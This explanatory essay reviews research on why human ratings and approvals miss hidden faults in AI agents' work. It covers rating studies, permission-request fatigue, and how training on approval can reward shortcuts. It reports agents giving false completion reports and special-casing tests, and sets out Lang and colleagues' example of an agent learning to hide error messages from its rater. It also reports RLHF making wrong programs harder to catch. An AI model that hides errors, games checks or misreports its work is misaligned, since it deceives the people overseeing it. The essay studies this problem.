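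The customers in the panel's transcripts were simulated, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are more polite than real people and quicker to volunteer information. Their agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to vary how their simulated customers behaved by giving them personalities, from courteous to rude. Agents succeeded 38 per cent of the time with both the anxious and the sceptical customers, but the messages-only model's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

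They also replaced the model that played the customer. When Claude played the customer, 53 per cent of the conversations that the messages-only model approved had failed, compared with 68 per cent of all conversations. When GPT-5.4 did, the figures were 70 and 79 per cent. Satisfaction therefore carried a little information in both cases. The panel's ratings carried none, but that result does not hold for every rater and every set of tasks.

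The panel's sample was stratified, meaning the researchers chose transcripts to fill set groups instead of taking them as they came. The transcripts also appear to come from the 12 deliberately varied versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which were broken, and not from the 25 agents. The 57.5 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often approved work fails in ordinary use. If an agent failed one task in ten and the ratings were equally uninformative, about one in ten approved tasks would be a failure.

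The main limit of this evidence is that it counts failed tasks, which may not involve hidden side effects. In the t-shirt order, the agent left the work unfinished and gave a false report. The scoring would also catch unwanted changes if, as Zhou and colleagues describe, τ-bench requires the final database to match the expected state exactly. An agent that changed the right order but also cancelled another would then fail. Some of the failures that the panel approved could therefore involve collateral changes, but Bodhwani and colleagues don't count these separately.

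A database comparison also misses violations that leave the records correct, such as changing an order without first checking who is asking. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes.

None of these experiments measured how people rate a completed task with a hidden side effect, such as the payment fix that also rewrote the refund rule. There is little reason to expect people's ratings to be more accurate in those cases. A customer whose t-shirt order never changed will find out when the wrong shirt arrives, but nothing prompts the developer to look at refunds.

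### Ranking whole agents

Ratings that are a poor guide to one conversation can still be useful when averaged over many. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 25 agents and compared the agents in pairs. In the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the messages-only model gave the worse agent the higher average satisfaction 10.4 per cent of the time. In the 87 closer pairs, it did so 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

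The rater that saw the actions was wrong on 0.9 per cent of the wide pairs, and its overall ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates. On the close pairs it was wrong 31 per cent of the time, no better than the messages-only model. Some of these close-pair errors may come from noise in the success rates, which have a standard error of 3 to 6 percentage points per agent.

Stronger models tend to write better and finish more tasks, so average satisfaction over many conversations can separate a strong agent from a weak one even when the score for a single conversation doesn't show how well the agent did that task. This average can mislead when a weak agent writes well. One version of Qwen3-32B completed 37 per cent of its tasks and averaged 5.60 for satisfaction, while GPT-5.4 completed 77 per cent and averaged 5.56. Satisfaction is least reliable for comparing versions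 of similar ability, which is often what developers are doing when they choose a release.

### Star ratings from real coding sessions

People using an agent for their own work have more at stake than a panel or a paid role-player. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from such people for *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, using a method they call PULSE. The researchers are from Carnegie Mellon University and OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent. Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Whenever the agent finished a command and stopped, users saw a prompt in the chat window for a rating from one to five stars. In their example, the stars appear directly under the agent's statement that everything has been thoroughly tested.

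Users rated about 5 per cent of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions from nearly 1,000 people, with a mean of 4.07 stars. That rate is far higher than on Meta's chatbot, where one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the raters are still a small and self-selected group. Only about 13 per cent of them rated more than one session. Rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages than unrated ones, but the two groups were similar on the other 14 features that Chen and colleagues measured, such as the user's tone and the kinds of fault that came up. This suggests that users who gave no rating ran into much the same problems, although it doesn't show how many stars they would have given.

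With so few ratings, even a simple comparison of two models is imprecise. Based on 150 ratings for each, user satisfaction with Claude Sonnet 4 could have been anywhere from 4 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues narrowed the range to between 2 and 8 per cent higher by training a program to predict the missing ratings and using the real ones to correct for its errors. This method measures satisfaction more precisely, but it can't reveal faults that users missed.

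The program's best predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the stars people gave. The most useful predictors were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code (sent saved changes to a shared copy of the project). The program also used signs of poor testing and of features nobody had asked for. But another language model had identified these faults from the user's messages alone, so an unrequested feature counted only if the user mentioned it, and a side effect that nobody noticed would not have been recorded.

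Chen and colleagues had no database of correct results to compare with the ratings, so their closest measure of outcome was whether the session included a push or a commit. Ratings correlated with pushing code at 0.117 and with committing it at 0.101. In a sample this size, the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but each accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers take these correlations as a sign that ratings agree with objective outcomes. But pushing code is better seen as another form of approval, and a weaker one than keeping the code in the project, because a user who hasn't noticed a weakened check will push it along with everything else.

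Low ratings were more informative than high ones, which could mean either that the work was sound or that the user had not seen its faults. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated, concrete problems, such as failed tests, missing software and servers that did not respond properly. Users had spent several messages trying to recover and had become frustrated. In this sample, a low rating usually meant that something had visibly gone wrong.

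User ratings also ranked models differently from benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, yet users rated it nearly 8 per cent lower overall and preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. The gap was widest for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 per cent ahead on the benchmark but 18 per cent behind in the ratings. GPT-5 led on both measures for repairing failures in a project's automated checks.

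Chen and colleagues point out that agents in benchmarks mostly work alone on well-specified tasks, while real users work alongside the agent and steer it. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages in GPT-5 sessions and 19.2 in Claude sessions, and 45 per cent of GPT-5 sessions included a push, compared with 61 per cent of Claude sessions. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's users were giving up sooner. However, these users also complained less often that the agent had misunderstood them or left work unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation unless they left before complaining.

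Another possibility is that benchmark tests caught faults in Claude's work that its users never saw. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and the comparison for each type of task may include as few as 35 ratings per group.

The customer-service and coding studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. Bodhwani and colleagues knew whether each task had succeeded, but their raters had no stake in the outcome. Chen and colleagues studied real users working on real projects, but had no independent check of the code. In both studies, ratings fell when something went visibly wrong, and averages over many sessions showed some differences between agents. Neither study gives a reason to treat a high rating for one piece of work as evidence about the parts the user didn't see.

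The panel's individual ratings had no useful relationship with success, while individual coding ratings had a weak positive one with pushing and committing code. This may be because coding users could run the program, find a fault and lower their next rating, whereas the panel could only read. The difference may also come from what the ratings were compared with, because users' opinion of the work can affect whether they push the code but not whether a database is correct.

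## Why people who inspect the work still miss things

People who rate an agent mostly go by its messages and by whatever they happen to try. A user who opens the changed files, reads the log or checks the website has a better chance of finding a hidden side effect, but can still miss it. The evidence may be absent from what the user looks at or buried among other things, or the user may see it and misjudge it.

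All three can happen in the payment example. Even reading every changed line won't reveal the script that recalculated last month's refunds. If the agent changed 40 files, a developer may overlook the edit to the refund rule. They may also notice that the test now accepts any total within 0.05, but approve the change as a sensible allowance for rounding. Reading more slowly would help them find the refund edit and might help them question the test change.

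### Checking a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how well people check an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its user a written log of its steps alongside screenshots.

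In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could watch the agent, correct it and read its log. The final result was still wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. These counts exclude runs that hit technical trouble or ran out of time.

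In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed this, but the browser showed only two in the cart. The log was the agent's own account of its work, so anyone who relied on it would have repeated the agent's mistake.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. People also let some errors through knowingly. One participant knew that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought five was enough.

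In the second study, the researchers gave participants finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They tested three ways of summarising the work, and participants could always read the full log.

| Summary | What it showed | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps as a diagram | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
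| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have taken a similar approach. They had seen the evidence but wrongly concluded from it that the answer was correct. A sensible plan doesn't guarantee that the agent carried out each step properly.

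The last study tested a redesigned display, built around the checklist, that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
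|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. Accuracy rose by four percentage points, or two answers out of 48, because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

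When people missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display. This result is based on 11 missed errors per display, and the statistical uncertainty ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. The checklist put a green tick beside every requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the agent had not met it. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

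Twelve people are too few to show how large any of these effects are. But the participants knew that some answers might be wrong and had nothing else to do for the hour, and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. The questions also had definite answers that participants could look up, whereas someone checking for side effects has to look for a change without knowing whether there is one.

### What expert reviewers find

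People who know the code well can find a lot by reading it. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers (developers who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for three Python projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them which patches the agents had written.

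The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so they are strict or not entirely consistent, and a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A rate of 34 per cent, for example, would become 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the automated tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

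Some of the rejections concerned style or wordy code, which many users would never notice or mind. But the maintainers also found patches that broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the reported problem. The gap hardly changed when the researchers counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness over the final details doesn't explain it.

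The maintainers found faults that the tests had missed, even though they knew the patches had passed tests and couldn't run the projects' automated checks. The case for reading the code holds even if newer models write better patches, and even though the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments.

The maintainers may have missed other faults, and nobody knew how many the patches contained, so this figure is not a detection rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what gets past reviewers. The team ran the code before and after 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Nine changes brought no significant gain or made the software slower, and three more fell short of the promised improvement. Fourteen changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

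Some evidence, such as how fast the code runs, doesn't appear in the changed lines. One agent reported cutting a calendar program's calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a tighter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and they merged it about an hour after the agent had proposed it. Neither reported repeating the measurement. A patient reader might, however, have worked out the 14 changes in behaviour from the code.

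A merge doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research that found most agent pull requests receive no human review. In their own data, a project's history with an agent predicted acceptance better than the content of the change did. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70 per cent as the agent built up a record in the project. Trusting a contributor with a good record is reasonable, but it means some approval is based on earlier work.

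### Actions that leave no trace in the code

A maintainer who reviews a patch can see the whole product on the screen, but a developer reviewing an agent's work can't if the agent also ran commands, like the script that recalculated the shop's refunds. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, emphasise that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. The developer has the best chance of catching such an action when the agent asks permission for it.

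Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they review the agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

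"At least one type" includes developers who are relaxed only about letting an agent look things up on the internet. For individual types of action, the share who often skipped close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to skip close review of four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These findings are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence.

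Even a user who reads an approval request may not find evidence of side effects in it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but would run whatever code that file contains. The paper examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a single line of raw command text as the most common form of approval request. Technical users may be able to judge it, but other people typically can't.

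Anthropic's figures suggest that users rarely refuse permission requests from its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them, and an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives no comparable figure for users, but says that they approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. The approval rate of about 99 per cent in that post is for an automated reviewer.

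A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests. Someone has to plant a harmful request to find out whether people read the requests they approve.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

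An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to argue for making that check the default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people are probably more careful with a real project. But low stakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop over time. Most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen. The result doesn't show how many read it and thought it was safe, and how many clicked without reading.

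In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about their use of agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent believed they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

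The same users can be demanding when they have something worthwhile to judge. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent submits for approval before starting work. A plan briefly describes the whole job, and users see it while changing course is still easy. Many of those rejections presumably reflect users' preferences rather than any danger, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3 per cent of permission requests that users refuse. But it is evidence against the idea that people will approve anything an agent puts in front of them.

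Experienced users also approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. As users gain experience, they also go from interrupting about 5 per cent of the agent's steps to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This may well be a better use of attention, but it depends on the user noticing the problem, which is difficult when a command has no visible effect.

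### From maintainers to ordinary users

The four maintainers had the skill to read the changes, paid time to do it, and a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The changes were also short, with the human patches in their sample averaging about 17 lines. Few people who give an agent a thumbs-up have these advantages.

Even professional developers have little time to check an agent's work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents produce. More than half found it hard to review large changes or changes across many files, where evidence is easy to miss. Spotting problems in code that looked plausible was hard for 51 per cent. People also use agents to save effort, and checking the work cancels part of that saving. One participant in the Microsoft studies described being able to "shut [their]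 brain off" when using these systems.

Some buried evidence is easier to find once it is organised. Sahni (2026), in *Rasoi*, gave 12 developers a map of their own projects that marked which parts an agent had added, altered or removed. Over a week of use, the map helped them see whether a change had stayed within the request and notice unexpected restructuring. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these changes the developers would have found without the map. The map also covers only the structure of the code, and is useful only to people who understand that structure.

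Someone who can't read code could still judge a plain description of what the agent wants to do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it. The assistant's requests described each action in everyday words, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

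One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unrequested ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart to some extent. The unrequested action they allowed most often, at 88 per cent, was a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they allowed 32 per cent of unrequested actions. But 35 per cent of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read their private messages.

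The evidence here was present and easy to find, so misjudgement is the most likely cause. Inattention is still possible, because this group spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some participants may also have wanted the extra action, such as buying travel insurance for $12, in which case it wouldn't count as a side effect. Yan asked people beforehand about examples of such actions, and what the assistant ended up doing matched those earlier preferences about 75% of the time. The mismatches could include both real mistakes and changes of mind.

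Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The comparison with the other group is imperfect because part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, and participants saw only the requests that their own rules let through. Still, giving people more say over when the assistant had to ask did not make them stricter about what they approved. Participants reported a high sense of control whichever system they used.

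The simulation involved no real money, messages or files, and Yan paid people a flat ten dollars, so they had less reason to object than they would at home. But unrequested actions were unusually easy to notice, because the system disclosed each one separately, in plain words, before it happened. A user who rates finished work usually has to find such actions without being told about them.

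## What a model learns when approval is its reward

When a developer approves an agent's work without noticing that it weakened a check, the immediate damage is limited to one project. If that approval also becomes training data, the model becomes slightly more likely to weaken checks in other people's projects. The size of this effect depends on how often users notice shortcuts and how they rate an agent that admits it could not finish.

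### When a shortcut earns more approval than honesty

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An agent has a task that it cannot finish. It can report honestly that it did only part of the work, and users approve 40 per cent of such reports. Or it can take a shortcut that makes the work look finished, such as special-casing a test. Users approve the shortcut 90 per cent of the time if they don't notice it and 10 per cent of the time if they do. With a detection rate of d, the shortcut's expected approval is

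0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.9 − 0.8d

This is higher than 0.4 whenever d is below 0.625, so training on approval favours the shortcut unless users catch at least five in eight side effects. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the shortcut leads by 74 per cent to 40. In the last of the Microsoft studies, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 per cent. They were checking answers, not looking for side effects, but even at that detection rate the shortcut would lead by 47 per cent to 40.

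This threshold also depends on how often users approve honest partial reports, however observant they are. If they approved 60 per cent of these reports, the shortcut would earn more approval than an honest report only when the detection rate was below 37.5 per cent. If they approved 20 per cent, it would do so at any rate below 87.5 per cent. A developer who gives an agent a thumbs-down for correctly reporting that a test contradicts the pricing policy therefore makes shortcuts relatively more rewarding.

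Training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does, so it can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries. Once the model happens to try the shortcut, though, the higher approval for the result makes the model use it more often.

### What remains among the approved results

A company might hope to avoid the problem by keeping only approved work as training examples. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's results hide a side effect, users approve 85 per cent of clean results, and the detection rate is 20 per cent. The other approval figures stay as before. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of approved results that still hide a side effect:

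(0.10 × 0.74) / (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.85) = 0.088

In a batch of 1,000 results, users would approve 765 of the 900 clean ones and 74 of the 100 with side effects. Keeping only the approved results for training would lower the share with side effects from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent, but would also discard 135 clean results. If the detection rate fell below 6.25 per cent, users would approve results with side effects more often than clean ones, and filtering would raise the share with side effects above 10 per cent.

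More ratings of the same kind don't help, because users who lack the same evidence err in the same direction. With ten ratings each, the honest report would get more approvals than the shortcut by luck about 3 per cent of the time. With hundreds of ratings each, that would almost never happen, because the estimated approval rates would settle near 40 per cent for the honest report and 74 per cent for the shortcut.

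A thumbs-down also doesn't measure how much harm the agent did. Loosening one test and deleting a month of refund records would each get one thumbs-down if the user noticed, and probably a thumbs-up if not. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, and users notice 20 per cent of shortcuts. A noticed shortcut would then have to score −1.6 on average for honesty to do equally well. Counting every thumbs-down as −1 wouldn't fix this, because honest partial reports get thumbs-downs too.

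### A rater who sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues analyse the same problem without fixing any of these percentages. In their model, every trajectory has a return, which is its total true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation of the trajectory, such as a log, and forms a belief that assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced it. The rater then judges the observation by the average return of those trajectories, weighted by these probabilities, and chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

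Ordinary preference learning treats the rater as having seen everything. It therefore credits the rater's average to whatever the agent really did:

inferred return of a trajectory = average true return of all the trajectories the rater thinks possible, given what they saw

With unlimited comparisons, training recovers this inferred return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour ranks highest. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average inferred return, even if another policy has a higher average true return.

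If the rater infers a return above the true one, the difference is the overestimation error, and if the inferred return is below, it is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a trained policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average inferred return and also a higher average overestimation error. It looks better while the rater overestimates it more.
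- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true return. It gives the rater a more accurate picture, at too high a price.

The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends.

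### The agent that hides its error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a computer's Nvidia graphics chip, then may try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on that chip. It can also add an instruction that discards any error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves no trace in the log, which is all the rater sees.

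| What happened | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |

The last return is lower because the rater dislikes hidden errors and subtracts 1 for them. But a log that shows only the drivers could be hiding a failure or not. A rater who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This is still higher than the −4 for a visible error.

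If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's choices compare as follows.

| Policy | Average true return | Average inferred return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The policy that shows errors is actually the best one, but training selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with these probabilities, the agent learned to hide its errors.

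The rater in this example is already quite suspicious. In general, if the penalty for hiding is r, training favours hiding whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r). With a penalty of 1, the rater would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that a quiet log conceals a failure for training to favour showing errors. With no penalty, training would favour hiding unless the rater were certain.

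Greater suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, for a true return of 1, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and showing any error has an average return of −2.5, both in truth and in the rater's estimate, so training selects it. In this behavior, called overjustification, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because a visible failure scores better than a quiet log. Telling users to distrust agents more could similarly encourage needless test runs and long reports.

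### What the proof covers

Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't one that training would have selected, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation.

For any policy, the average inferred return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher inferred return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

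Training on a partial view doesn't always go wrong. If the rater in the first CUDA example were 90 per cent suspicious, training would select the honest policy. The result also doesn't show how often a real agent will hide things, because it concerns the best possible policy after unlimited feedback, and real training usually stops well short of that.

Some of the other assumptions favor the rater. The model's raters make only random errors in choosing and correctly work out the average value of everything they think possible, whereas participants in the Microsoft studies often had the evidence and misjudged it. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases where the agent directly influences what the rater sees by reporting on its own work. A coding agent writes the summary that its user reads, which gives it another way to create false beliefs.

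The exception is a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves in general and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Such a rater's estimates would be right on average, even without seeing any of a particular job, so the trouble comes from gaps in raters' knowledge or reasoning. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It would also leave little use for ratings, since the user could already predict, for example, exactly how often an agent special-cases tests.

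### Recovering what the rater really wants

Part of the problem is that ordinary training does not account for the rater's limited view. If developers knew what the rater saw and believed, they could search for the true returns that would explain the rater's choices. But if two sets of returns give every observation the same average, the rater will make the same choices under both, and developers cannot tell them apart however much feedback they collect.

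Lang and colleagues define the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to the returns that meet two conditions. Under the rater's beliefs, the change must average to zero for each possible observation, and it must be one that could arise from adding up rewards for the individual states the agent passes through. If the only such change is zero, feedback determines the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, some uncertainty remains even with perfect knowledge of the rater.

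The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so we can infer only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. A return function would fit the feedback equally well if it gave a very high value to success with error messages off and lowered the value of ordinary success to keep the average the same, but an agent trained on it would hide errors.

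Another of their examples lacks this ambiguity. The agent can install NumPy, a package for numerical work, either quietly or with a long log that the rater would rather not see. If the rater doubts that a quiet log means success, ordinary training selects the long log. If training accounts for the rater's beliefs, it recovers the true returns and the agent installs the package quietly.

In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the truly best policy. The adjusted training found it in three and failed in the CUDA case with a 50 per cent suspicion. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. All four were toy problems with a simulated rater whose choice probabilities were known exactly, so they show only that the method can work in principle.

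Inferring returns from real users' feedback would require knowing what each user believes on seeing a result. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred returns, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity. Where ambiguity remains, some returns that fit the feedback would lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

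*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea of treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. When the robot hand hovered in front of a ball, raters thought they saw it grasp the ball, so their approval would count in favour of grasping. In the payment example, approval would count in favour of correct rounding. The work is still theoretical, and a developer's thumbs-up doesn't show what the developer believed.

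### Wrong programs that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The researchers trained two small models this way and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after the training.

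One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. The other model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run the code and write their own tests. Both tasks came with known correct answers or thorough tests, and the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

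For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

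| | Passage questions, task-specific reward | Passage questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

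After training, the wrong programs were harder to catch with this kind of checking. Before, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but now some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read and left evaluators more dependent on tests.

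This is close to special-casing a test, although the programs didn't have to contain stored answers. Evaluators could read the whole program, but training had made the faults harder to find. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

### What survives a later challenge

The passage-question results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that between 86 and 88 per cent did not contain enough information to settle the question, so the trained model could rarely work out the answer. The reward model had not received the story, so it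 could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, their models at first gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness.

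They also tried the new set-up with the old cuts to the stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward didn't rise as accuracy fell. So the original pattern depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted, as well as on the missing text.

The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward. Still, a developer who found these faults in a real training run would fix them, so the passage results are poor evidence about what ordinary training does.

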